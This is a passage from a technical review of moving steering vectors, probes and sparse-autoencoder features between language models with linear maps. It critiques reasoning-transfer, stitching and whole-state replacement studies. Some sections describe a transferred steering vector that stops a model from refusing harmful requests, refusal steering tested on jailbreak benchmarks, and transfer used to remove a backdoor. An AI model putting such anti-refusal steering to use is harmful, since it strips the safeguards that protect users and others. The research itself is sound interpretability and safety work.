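| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0% | 26.8% | 31.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| gemma-2-9B | gemma-2-2B | 3.5% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| gemma-2-2B | gemma-2-9B | 6.2% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

Transfer between model families also worked. A vector from Qwen1.5-14B raised gemma-2-9B's score from 3.5% to 24.2%, close to the result with the vector from the smaller Gemma model.

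In the second set, v was the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, and every model received the reasoning prompt. In the best-known result, a vector from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 61.1% to 71.3% on AGIEval Math. The vector and the map both came from a different set of problems, so the result doesn't depend on fitting them to the test.

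The steered base model outscored the post-trained 14B model, which scored 67.8%, but the post-trained model is a weak standard of comparison. The post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on the same test, and on another benchmark the post-trained 14B model did worse than its base version. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran all the models without the usual chat format and stopped each answer at 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered the post-trained models' scores.

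Other transfers of mathematical reasoning helped little or not at all. With the same procedure, a vector from the 14B models lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 52.3% to 49.5%. Gemma-3-12B's score rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%, although its post-trained version scored 76.7%.

### What the rank of UNLOCK's map shows

UNLOCK has the form of a low-rank map, but its results provide little evidence about how many directions a transfer needs. The problem is clear from the algebra at the smallest and largest values of k.

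When k = 1, V_A and V_B are single columns and C is a number, so v′ is always a multiple of V_B. After v′ is scaled to length 1, only its sign can depend on v, so the injected vector is the target's own leading direction on the chosen questions. Because UNLOCK doesn't subtract the mean, that direction is probably close to the target's average state.

In the first set of experiments, the search chose k = 1 for three of the 24 combinations of models and tests whose settings are reported. One was gemma-2-9B on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 21.0% to 74.3%. The source contributed at most a sign at each layer to this improvement. Even that sign may mean nothing, because v was a principal component here, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

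When k = n, the restriction has no effect because the k directions span all n states. v′ is then the same as the ordinary least-squares solution with the smallest coefficients. This was the case in eight of the 24 combinations, including both Qwen1.5 results in the table above.

The appendix includes a rank sweep with n = 512. The map's error in predicting the target's states fell until k reached about 128, then rose. Balasubramanian and colleagues take this as strong evidence that low-rank maps capture capabilities better. Their description suggests that they measured the error on the questions used for fitting, but that error would reach zero at k = n. The rise therefore presumably comes from new questions, in which case it would be ordinary overfitting. The sweep also measures error over whole states, whereas a transferred vector only has to be right along one direction.

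The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. The best rank k ranged from 1 to 1,024, with no clear pattern across models or tests. In one example, Qwen1.5-14B, steered at rank 512, answered an English question in Chinese. The researchers attribute such failures to high rank, but their search selected rank 512 for the same pair of models on MATH.

They also found that the differences between the two versions of a source model fill only about 4 to 12 dimensions, as measured by a variance-based effective rank. This is good evidence that the change within the source is compact. But a map of that rank might not capture the same change in another model, because the top singular vectors of ordinary states may not contain it.

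### When the target already has the ability

If a prompt can produce the same behaviour, the transferred vector needs to carry very little information, because it only has to trigger step-by-step reasoning that the target model can already do. The gemma-2 results fit this account. The 9B model gained as much from the vector as from the prompt, and the 2B model gained little from either. Balasubramanian and colleagues similarly conclude that UNLOCK can elicit abilities the target model already has but cannot add new ones.

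So a successful transfer is evidence only that a linear map can match the directions that switch on a way of working in each model. It doesn't show that the small subspace contains the ability to solve equations, or that the two models solve them in the same way. The vector is unlikely to work by supplying answers, a possibility that Tang and colleagues' patching experiments left open. UNLOCK adds the same vector whatever the question, so the vector can't contain the answer to each one.

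Even the narrower claim needs a control that the study doesn't report, in which a random direction goes through the same search over strengths. These models perform far below their ability when told to give only the answer, and many disturbances might be enough to make them start reasoning instead. The case with k = 1 makes this a serious possibility. Comparing the transferred vector with one computed from the target's own two prompts would also show how much was lost in the transfer.

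The result for Qwen3-14B-Base is harder to explain as a substitute for prompting, because the model gained 10 points even with a reasoning prompt. But the researchers tried only one wording of that prompt. They also found that steered models repeated themselves less and began their answers in fewer ways, often with a phrase such as "To solve the". To test whether the vector helps mainly by improving how answers begin, one could start the unsteered model's answers with the same phrases and measure how much of the gain this produces.

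### Steering vectors moved by full maps

Other studies of steering transfer do not restrict the rank of the map. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that models with the same tokenizer and training data have hidden states related by a linear map with an offset. They reason that each model stores a projection of the same universal set of features, so one can map hidden states from a smaller model to the shared space and from there to a larger model.

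This argument is incomplete when the source model is smaller than the target. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model has 2,304 units per layer and the 9-billion-parameter one has 3,584, so the outputs of a linear map from the smaller to the larger span at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. If the larger model keeps features that the smaller one has projected away, no linear map can restore them. This matters less for a steering vector, because the map has to preserve only that vector's direction.

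Bello and colleagues trained the map on ten million tokens. They then computed a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests in each of the two Gemma models and transferred it to the other. Both transferred vectors had about the same effect as one computed in the target model. This is their most direct evidence, although they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength.

Their formula for transferring a vector also adds the map's offset, which should cancel for a steering vector. Every transferred vector therefore includes the same extra component, whatever the behaviour. Injecting the offset alone would show whether it contributed to the effect.

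Their other evidence, from multiple-choice questions, is weaker. They steered the 9B model with its own vectors and with transferred ones, and the two resulting sets of preferences were highly correlated across questions. But both sets came from the same model, so if steering were weak, they would correlate closely even if the transferred vectors did nothing. Correlating the changes from the unsteered model's preferences would avoid this problem.

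They also compared the 16,384 feature directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from each model. A least-squares map from the 9B list to the 2B list left an error with a norm of about 114, far lower than for random matrices. But if every feature direction has length 1, as is common, the whole 2B list has a norm of only 128, and regression on 3,584 unrelated predictors would reduce that to about 113 through overfitting alone. The error for random matrices was presumably higher because their entries were larger. The comparison also pairs features by their position in the two lists, which is arbitrary, so it would probably miss a relationship even if there were one.

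*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear transformation between two models' representation spaces generalised from some concepts to others. This is evidence that the transformation captured some of the relationship between the spaces, rather than only matching the directions used to fit it. The paper also reports that steering vectors from smaller models could control larger ones.

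Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, applied steering transfer to safety tasks, including making models refuse harmful prompts and removing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, transferred vectors changed the outputs in the predicted way. Removing a backdoor resembles eliciting reasoning in that the vector acts on something already present in the target model.

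According to Bello and colleagues, this work relied mainly on nonlinear autoencoders to map between models and had mixed or negative results with linear maps. A nonlinear map f does not convert a vector v into a single corresponding vector, because the displacement f(x + v) − f(x) depends on the starting state x. Such a map could therefore succeed even if the two models share a switch but the correspondence between their directions changes from one input to the next. Bello and colleagues also note that the maps were trained on the same data as the steering vectors. The maps may therefore be accurate for the behaviours in question but not for others.

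### Anchor coordinates and five model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, transfer directions between models without fitting a regression. They describe each direction by its cosines with a model's states for 300 anchor prompts, much as relative representations describe states. They average these descriptions over several source models, then use the target model's anchor states to convert the average into a vector in that model's space.

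With one source model, and apart from overall scale, this amounts to

v′ = vX̂ᵀŶ,

where the rows of X̂ and Ŷ are the two models' centred anchor states, scaled to length 1. X̂ᵀŶ is a cross-covariance matrix like the one that Procrustes alignment decomposes as UΣVᵀ. Procrustes removes Σ to obtain a rotation, whereas the anchor method keeps it and so amplifies the directions that covary most across the anchors. The map has a rank of at most 300. Its reverse is its transpose, so the two transfer rules coincide here even though the map isn't a rotation.

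The table shows the results of steering Mistral-7B with vectors from the other four families. Each number is the change in a behaviour's score as the steering strength rises from −5 to +5. For refusal, the score is the share of responses that a safety classifier rates as safe.

| Behaviour | Transferred vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
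| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger rather than joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The transferred vectors worked clearly better than the random ones, but for sentiment and emotion they had less than half the effect of Mistral's own. For refusal, the gap between transferred vectors and Mistral's own was much smaller. Kim and Han also tried a vector for mathematics, computed from the difference between mathematical and other questions. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 64% to below 10% at either extreme of strength, whether the vector was transferred or Mistral's own. Evidently, steering with a direction that represents a topic doesn't necessarily improve the corresponding skill.

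They also trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of some models and tested them on those of another. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the classifiers assigned prompts to the correct one of ten behaviours 83% of the time. Most of the ten categories came from different datasets, so a classifier could separate school mathematics problems from film reviews by topic or style alone, which weakens the evidence for shared behaviour. Telling angry texts from joyful ones within a single dataset was harder, with a ranking score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

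Only Gemma fitted poorly. In anchor coordinates, matching directions had an average cosine of 0.79 among the other four families but only 0.19 between Gemma and the rest. The ten-way classifiers were right 16% of the time on Gemma, not far above the 10% chance level. Gemma's mathematics direction still agreed fairly well with those of the other families, with a cosine of about 0.62, but its directions for factual and scientific questions had slightly negative cosines.

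Gemma's poor fit may come more from the method than from the model. Anchor coordinates give the most weight to the directions in which a model's states vary most, and in Gemma those may have little to do with the behaviours. Sadeghi and Becker found signs of this in a later Gemma model, where the mean difference for sentiment was a poor probe. Their ridge maps, which can rescale directions, still preserved 86 to 91% of probe performance into and out of Gemma. A rotation did noticeably worse for sentiment probes moved into Gemma. UNLOCK's least-squares maps also carried a reasoning vector from Qwen1.5 into gemma-2-9B. One could test this explanation by rescaling each model's principal components to equal variance before computing the anchor coordinates. If Gemma then agreed with the other families, it would have the shared directions, and its poor fit would come from how strongly its states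 vary along them.

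## Which uses need the whole activation state translated?

A map needs to be accurate along only one direction to move a steering vector, and along only a few more to sort texts into a few categories. Choosing the next token is more demanding, and replacing a state partway through a network requires accuracy along every direction that the later layers use. Results generally get worse as the use becomes more demanding, but some reported failures are due more to the tests than to the maps.

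### Reading one model's states with another's output head

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether one model's output head (its unembedding matrix) can decode another model's final states after a linear map with an offset. They kept both models frozen.

They started with classification, using models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a linear classifier on the target model's vectors and applied it to vectors mapped from a source model. In their main comparisons, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points for sentiment, news topics and encyclopedia categories, and by up to 5.8 points for question type. The appendix shows a much larger drop on a test of logical inference, from 87.9% to 61.3%. The 87.9% baseline is probably an error, since the same target model scores 59.1% and 62.4% on this test elsewhere in the paper.

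The classifier's confidence transferred less reliably. Gorbett and Jana used it to separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. On the question dataset, the ranking score fell from 0.92 to 0.77 for one pair of models and rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for another. Gorbett and Jana treat higher scores as a success, but a large rise also means the map changed the target's confidence.

One text-generation experiment used ridge regressions fitted on 4,000 examples for each of 34 pairs of models. The source model processes the text so far, the regression converts its final state into the target model's space, and the target's output head picks the next token. The best pairs wrote coherent answers, which two language models acting as judges rated 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10. Large models on their own scored 6.5 to 7.1, and the failed pairs scored below 2.

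The source model does all the computation before the head, so the combined model should be at best about as capable as the source. In ten transfers tested on exam questions, it never scored higher than the source. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and 68% through Llama-3-8B's head, while Llama scored 58% alone and 48% through Qwen's.

Generation quality also depended on the tokenizers. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the judges' scores correlated at 0.898 with the share of positions at which the two tokenizers produce the same token. One possible explanation involves the two heads, W_A and W_B, which have one column for each token. The source alone gives the token scores xW_A, and the combined model gives xMW_B, so it reproduces the source's predictions if MW_B is close to W_A. This requires matching columns to stand for the same tokens. Different tokenizers also make the training pairs worse,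 because one state in a pair may reflect a few more characters of text than the other.

However, the correlation overstates how well tokenizers predict success. The larger pairs with very low token matches involve only three target models, two Gemma models and Mistral-7B, so other properties of those models could explain the results. Success also depends on which model supplies the states and which supplies the head. Mistral-Nemo's states worked with Qwen2.5-14B's head (4.13), but Qwen2.5-14B's states failed with Mistral-Nemo's head (1.86), although the token match is 0.672 in both directions.

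Small source models failed even when the tokenizers were identical. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the source's limited capacity, but that can't be the full explanation, because the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 3.40 with its own head and 1.06 with the largest model's head. Its states therefore contained enough information for better text. The map was fitted to reproduce the larger model's states, many of which a small model cannot predict. Choosing the map M so that MW_B is close to W_A might work better.

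### Why the middle layers scored zero

Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps at several depths between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives accuracy on 100 exam questions.

| Depth of both states | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter, one half or three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

They conclude that linear alignability emerges only in the last one or two layers, and that it reflects a shared output space rather than shared reasoning. But they passed every mapped state straight to the target model's output head. A map from the middle of Qwen to the middle of Llama estimates a middle-layer Llama state. That state normally passes through another 16 layers before it reaches the head, so even a perfect map would probably have failed this test.

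The same problem arises within single models when researchers use the logit lens, which applies the output head to earlier layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the technique assumes that a state is already in the format the output layer expects, which may not be true. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) notes that logit lens readings can be poorly calibrated, especially at early layers. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes a remedy, the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear map from each layer to the head's format.

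The sweep lacks a control that reads Llama's own middle-layer states with Llama's head. If these states also score 0%, the sweep provides no evidence about alignment in the middle layers. The same control could explain the asymmetry one layer before the end, since Llama's last layer may change the state less than Qwen's does.

Gorbett and Jana also report that the middle-layer maps fitted their training data almost exactly, with an error of about 10⁻¹². No linear map with a few thousand inputs could fit 1.55 million pairs of real states that closely, so the figure probably measures how precisely the computer solved the equations rather than how well the middle layers align.

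A fairer test runs the rest of the target network on the mapped state, as in model stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using linear maps between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They joined the Pythia and GPT-2 models at or before the midpoint, and the Gemma-2 models about three quarters of the way through. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better. A rise of 0.7 halves the typical probability a model gives the correct token.

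| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The first half of GPT-2 small, joined to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone. This shows that linear maps can work earlier than the last layer or two. The other combinations lost more performance, and all these pairs are easier cases than Qwen and Llama because the models in each pair share a tokenizer and training data.

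Evidence from unrelated model families supports the same conclusion, including the probes and steering vectors that transferred between middle layers. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were most consistently similar halfway through their layers. Its transfer experiments used a nonlinear map at that depth, so the results don't show that a linear map would be enough.

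### Moving a dictionary of features

Chen and colleagues wanted the maps mainly for transferring sparse autoencoders between models. Each feature in an autoencoder has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the activation state. The detecting direction transfers by the same rule as a probe, and the writing direction by the same rule as a steering vector. A few matrix products therefore turn the smaller model's autoencoder into one for the larger model.

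The moved dictionary is a poor autoencoder until it is trained further. It left 39 to 52% of the larger model's variance unexplained, compared with 11 to 21% for the original dictionary in the smaller model. Chen and colleagues suggest that rank is part of the reason. GPT-2 small has 768 units and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so the moved dictionary can cover at most 768 of the larger model's directions.

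Their other results suggest that rank matters little here. Mapping GPT-2 medium's states down to 768 dimensions and back raised its loss by only 0.04, while also passing them through the autoencoder raised it by 0.96. In GPT-2 small, the autoencoder raised the loss by just 0.08. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the mapped states and those the autoencoder learned to rebuild. Training the map for accurate round trips may contribute, because the map can achieve them by storing information about the larger model in directions that the smaller model's dictionary doesn't cover.

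The round trip also shows that GPT-2 medium can work almost normally with only three quarters of its activation directions, if they are suitably chosen. For Gemma-2 9B, a round trip through 2,304 of its 3,584 dimensions raised the loss more, from 2.36 to 2.66.

The moved dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia models, an autoencoder that started from it needed 30 to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch to explain around 90% of the variance. This figure includes the computation for fitting the map, about 1% of a full training run. It excludes training the smaller model's autoencoder, which takes about two thirds as much computation as a full run on the larger model. The method therefore saves computation only if someone already has the smaller autoencoder or needs it anyway. For small dictionaries, fitting the map can use as much computation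 as the method saves.

Some features transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences so that the structure stayed the same but the content changed, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, and semantic otherwise. They measured whether each feature contributed to next-token predictions in the same way before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

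Probes for programming code and for the language of a text also transferred poorly. Retraining them on the same moved features restored their accuracy, so the features evidently still contained the information, but the old probe weights no longer fit them.

How well a map transfers steering vectors can depend heavily on the text used to fit it. Chen and colleagues fitted the Gemma maps on English web text and used them to transfer vectors that steer a model to answer in another language. A German vector moved from the 9B model to the 2B model produced German 79% of the time, close to the 81% for the 2B model's own vector. For Hungarian the figures were 6% and 72%, and for Latvian 0% and 50%. Transfer generally worked better for languages more common in the web text. Both models may organise Hungarian and Latvian similarly, but a map fitted on text that rarely contains these languages has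 little chance to learn their directions.

### Mapping a new model onto labelled concepts

An autoencoder's features are easier to use once they are labelled, but labelling them takes a lot of work. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) proposed labelling one autoencoder's features and mapping other models onto them. They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features from a middle-to-late layer of Gemma-2-2B. To find a concept in a new model, a user selects the relevant labels, and the map turns them into a direction in that model. The map must therefore work for thousands of concepts, although each request uses only one direction.

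Puri and colleagues fitted their maps on 500,000 sentences, using each unit's highest activation in each sentence. Procrustes alignment on states scaled to length 1 gave the best results in almost every test. They also moved steering vectors from the atlas to Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with vectors computed in Llama itself. The table shows how many percentage points each vector added to the share of texts that expressed the intended concept.

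| Llama layer | Llama's own vector | Moved by Procrustes | Moved by linear regression | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

On average, the Procrustes vectors had about 85% of the effect of Llama's own vectors. They worked in layers well before the last one or two, which is further evidence against Gorbett and Jana's conclusion. But the score measures only whether a concept appears in the text, so repetitive or confused text can score highly.

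Regression's failure is less informative. In a test that required finding the right Llama feature for a concept, its score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 with 10,000 training sentences to 0.03 with 500,000. More data should reduce ordinary overfitting. One possible cause of the drop is that a larger sample contains more atlas features that are active only a few times, and regression without a penalty can give these enormous weights. Repeating the test with a ridge penalty would show whether the problem was regression itself or the lack of regularisation.

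Finding a concept is much easier than rebuilding the whole state. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary jointly on four language models with about 1 billion parameters each, then attached new models without changing the dictionary. The table compares a linear map, as in Atlas-Alignment, with a new encoder and decoder trained for the added model. The variance figure is relative to an autoencoder built only for the added model, and the correlation measures how similarly a feature responds in the new and original models.

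| Model and method | Relative variance explained | Feature correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, linear map | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3, trained encoder and decoder | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5, linear map | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5, trained encoder and decoder | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The linear map kept most of the agreement about when features are active but lost about a third of the reconstruction, so it may be good enough for searching by concept but not for replacing the state. Even with a shared dictionary, the models use the features somewhat differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how each feature affects the output, and the scores correlated at only 0.48 between models.

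### Replacing a state partway through

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, used whole-state maps to correct a model's answers. They paired five teacher models with four smaller students, giving 20 pairs. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. For each question that the teacher answered correctly and the student didn't, they inserted the mapped teacher state into the student:

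new state = (1 − α) × student state + α × mapped teacher state,

after rescaling the mapped state to match the size of the student's. The procedure corrected 14.0 to 50.0% of the TruthfulQA answers, depending on the pair, and 8.5 to 43.3% of the GSM8K answers. The averages were about 25% on both.

These results are weak evidence that whole-state replacement works, because the successful interventions kept much of the student's own state. Full replacement corresponds to α = 1. On GSM8K, no answers improved at α = 0.8 or above, and the best setting was nearly always 0.25. On TruthfulQA, the median best setting was 0.5.

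Armstrong and colleagues take the failure at high α as a sign that mathematical representations are fragile, but their description of the method suggests a simpler explanation. They compute one vector from the question and appear to insert it at every generated token. With α near 1, the student would receive almost the same state at every step, so it could hardly work through a calculation.

The reported rates are also the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, apparently chosen on the same questions used to measure success. As with UNLOCK, any disturbance might have changed some answers. Inserting the mapped state for a different question, with the same search over settings, would show how much the teacher's information contributed. It would also help to know how many correct answers became wrong.

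The quality of the fit did not predict the correction rate (correlation −0.071). Armstrong and colleagues infer that getting the direction right matters more than explaining variance. But there is little reason to expect a positive correlation, because they fit the map to predict the student's own states, including those that led to wrong answers. A perfect map would return the student's original state and correct nothing, so any correction has to come from the difference between the mapped state and the original.

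Other studies also found that a good fit at one layer doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), the mapped states fitted well after normalisation, but replacing the receiver's state with them damaged its performance. The mapped states had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiver's own states. Correcting the length helped only slightly, so most of the damage came from errors in direction.

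One remedy is to train the map on its effects in later layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that, for large vision models, matching the receiving network's final features gave better accuracy than matching its states at the joined layer. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to the stored results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it. Its training method penalises differences in all later layers.

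### Two controls and the headline fit

Armstrong and colleagues put their average R² at about 0.50 for TruthfulQA and 0.40 for GSM8K. Their comparison of different kinds of map gives lower figures:

| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Rotation | −0.557 | −1.290 |
| Sparse regression | 0.014 | not reported |
| Ridge regression on shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |

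The difference probably comes from the amount of training data and the choice of layers. The headline figure for TruthfulQA covers all layer combinations and uses about 570 training questions. The ridge averages in the table match those from a separate experiment, which used 200 training questions and only layers three quarters of the way through each model. The lower figures are the right ones to compare with the controls.

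Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the sparse map's failure that alignment depends on the full activation vector. That failure doesn't rule out a small subspace, because a low-rank map can use every unit. They could have tested for a small subspace by limiting the rank of the ridge map and measuring how far R² fell.

The sparse map may also have failed only because its penalty was too strong. Their software's sparse regression sets every weight to zero when the penalty is larger than the covariance between each input and the output. They scaled every state to length 1, which makes these covariances tiny. Suppose the teacher's states have a total variance of 0.2 spread over 4,096 units, and the student's have 0.1 over 2,048. The average variance per unit is then about 0.00005 in both, so the covariance between two typical units can't exceed that, even if they are perfectly correlated.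 The penalty was 0.0001, so under these assumptions most of the map would be zero however closely the models matched.

Scaling could explain the failed rotation too. The ridge map had an offset and could change the size of the states, but Armstrong and colleagues describe the rotation without either. Suppose the variances are again 0.2 and 0.1, the rotation lines up the average states, and the remaining variation correlates at 0.5. Then

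R² = 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.2)) / 0.1 ≈ −0.6,

which is close to the reported −0.557. If we centre the states and allow one scaling factor, the same rotation gives R² = 0.5² = 0.25. Most of the improvement in this example comes from the scaling, because the rotation has already lined up the averages.

So the spaces may still differ only by a rotation, an offset and a change of scale, despite the negative score. The sample is also small, and 200 questions can determine the rotation in at most 200 directions. Even if a correctly measured R² were low, a rotation could still be useful, since rotations between models trained on single languages also had large errors but gave the best retrieval.

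### When a map fails in a new domain

Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Transfer failed in both directions for all 20 pairs. Armstrong and colleagues call this strong evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces.

Such strongly negative scores require some error besides orthogonality, such as predicting the wrong average. If the teacher's arithmetic states varied only along directions perpendicular to its verbal ones, a ridge map fitted on verbal questions would discard that variation and give the same output for every arithmetic problem. If that output were the student's average arithmetic state, R² would be 0.

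An error in the average alone could produce this result, even if the domains shared a subspace. Suppose the map predicts every difference between arithmetic problems perfectly but adds the same error to all its outputs. If that error is 2.2 times the typical distance of a student state from the average, R² is 1 − 2.2², or about −3.8.

The results for individual students make this kind of explanation more plausible. Each range below covers all five teachers.

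| Student | Verbal map on arithmetic | Arithmetic map on verbal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −1.9 to −1.8 | −1.7 to −1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.1 to −2.5 | −1.3 to −1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.8 to −2.4 | −1.2 to −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −8.2 to −7.9 | −3.2 to −2.9 |

The score depends heavily on the student and hardly at all on the teacher. We would expect this if the score mainly reflected how far the student's average state moves between the two datasets, relative to how much its states vary within each one. Subtracting each dataset's average before scoring would test this. Measuring the principal angles between a single model's verbal and arithmetic states would test orthogonality directly.

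Even if the two domains' subspaces were orthogonal, one linear map could serve both, since it can treat perpendicular directions independently, but it would need training examples from both domains. Gorbett and Jana's classification experiments suggest how much such examples can help. When they fitted maps only on encyclopedia articles and film reviews, accuracy on DBpedia, a dataset with 14 categories, was 54 to 80%, compared with 99% for the target model's own vectors. Adding 128 DBpedia texts to the fitting data raised accuracy to between 94 and 97%.

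## When is a subspace enough in theory?

Translating a subspace is enough if the receiving network's output depends almost entirely on that subspace and the map is accurate within it. A short derivation makes this precise and shows how a map with an excellent fit can still ruin the output.

### A bound on the output error

Let y be B's own state for an input, ŷ the state that replaces it, and g(y) the output that B's later layers compute from y. Let P be the projection onto a chosen subspace with k dimensions. Suppose some function h predicts the output from the projected state alone, with an error of at most ε:

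‖g(z) − h(zP)‖ ≤ ε

for every state z that B's later layers receive, whether B computed it or we inserted it. Suppose also that h changes at most L times as fast as its input, so that ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖.

We can then get from g(ŷ) to g(y) in three steps. Going from g(ŷ) to h(ŷP) changes the value by at most ε. Going from h(ŷP) to h(yP) changes it by at most L‖(ŷ − y)P‖, and going from h(yP) to g(y) adds at most another ε. Therefore

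‖g(ŷ) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖(ŷ − y)P‖ + 2ε.

Mapping errors outside the subspace affect the output only through ε, however large they are.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove a similar bound for model stitching in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, using the whole activation space instead of the subspace. Under their bound, the stitched network's root-mean-square error on the task is at most B's own error plus L times the error of the best linear map. They conclude that good alignment is sufficient for stitching but not necessary. The subspace bound gives one reason it isn't necessary, since a stitch can work despite large errors outside P.

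Insulla and colleagues also show that stitching may not test alignment when only a linear head remains after the stitch. With squared-error loss, the best stitched network is exactly as accurate as A would be with a linear head of its own. This is because the stitch and B's head multiply into a single matrix, which training can make equal to the best linear head for A. The argument requires that B's head can produce any combination of outputs, so it can have no more outputs than units. A ten-class classifier usually meets this condition, but a language model with more tokens in its vocabulary than units does not.

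### What the bound requires

The bound can be small with a small k only if B's output depends on few directions. Enlarging the subspace lowers ε, so the rank we need is the smallest that makes ε acceptable for the purpose. Causal tests can estimate ε, for example by replacing everything outside the subspace with values from other inputs and measuring how much the output changes.

Network A also has to encode those directions linearly. Regressing the k coordinates of yP on A's state gives the best linear map for this purpose. The map's rank is at most k, and B's variance in other directions doesn't affect it. But A may encode the information nonlinearly. Suppose B's output depends on an angle θ, spread evenly between −180 and 180 degrees, and A stores it as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). A's state determines θ completely, yet the best linear map explains only 6/π², or about 61%, of θ's variance.

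The remaining directions need harmless values. The condition on ε covers inserted states as well as ordinary ones, so a dormant pathway outside the subspace would violate it. Filling these directions with B's average values reduces the risk. We can also keep B's own values for the same input, which gives the state ŷP + y(I − P). This differs from y only inside the subspace, so the 2ε term disappears as long as g changes at most L times as fast as that part of the state. However, keeping B's own values makes for a poor test of whether the subspace is enough, because those values may already contain the answer. Using values from a different input avoids this problem.

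Finally, all of this has to hold on the inputs of interest, because ε, L and the mapping error all depend on the set of inputs. The failed transfers between verbal questions and arithmetic problems show how much the mapping error can change from one set to another.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. L describes the worst case, and for a deep network it can be very large even if most small errors barely change the output. The bound also treats every change in the output as an error, although a language model's most likely token stays the same until another becomes more likely. The bound is therefore more useful for diagnosing why a map failed than for predicting how badly it will fail.

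### Two numerical cases

Suppose B's state for some input has a value of 3 along one direction and a remainder of length 10 spread over the other directions. B's output is twice the value along the first direction, plus a contribution of at most 0.05 from the remainder, so it is about 6. A map gives 2.9 for the first value and zero for everything else. Its error is 96% of the state's length, but the output is wrong by at most 0.3.

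Now suppose a later layer acts as a steep switch. Its output is 0 while the first value is below 2.99, then rises 500 times as fast as that value, up to 6. When the first value is 3, the output is 5. A second map reproduces the whole state except that it gives 2.99 instead of 3 for the first value. Its error is a thousandth of the state's length, but the output drops to 0.

| | Large harmless error | Small amplified error |
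|---|---|---|
| Error over the whole state | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| Error inside the subspace | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| L | 2 | 500 |
| ε | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bound on output error | 0.3 | 5 |

R² would rank these maps in the wrong order.

### When identical predictions imply a linear match

The bound assumes that A linearly encodes the directions B uses, but it doesn't explain why a separately trained network would do so. Identifiability theory offers a reason by studying what can be inferred about a model's internal states from its predictions.

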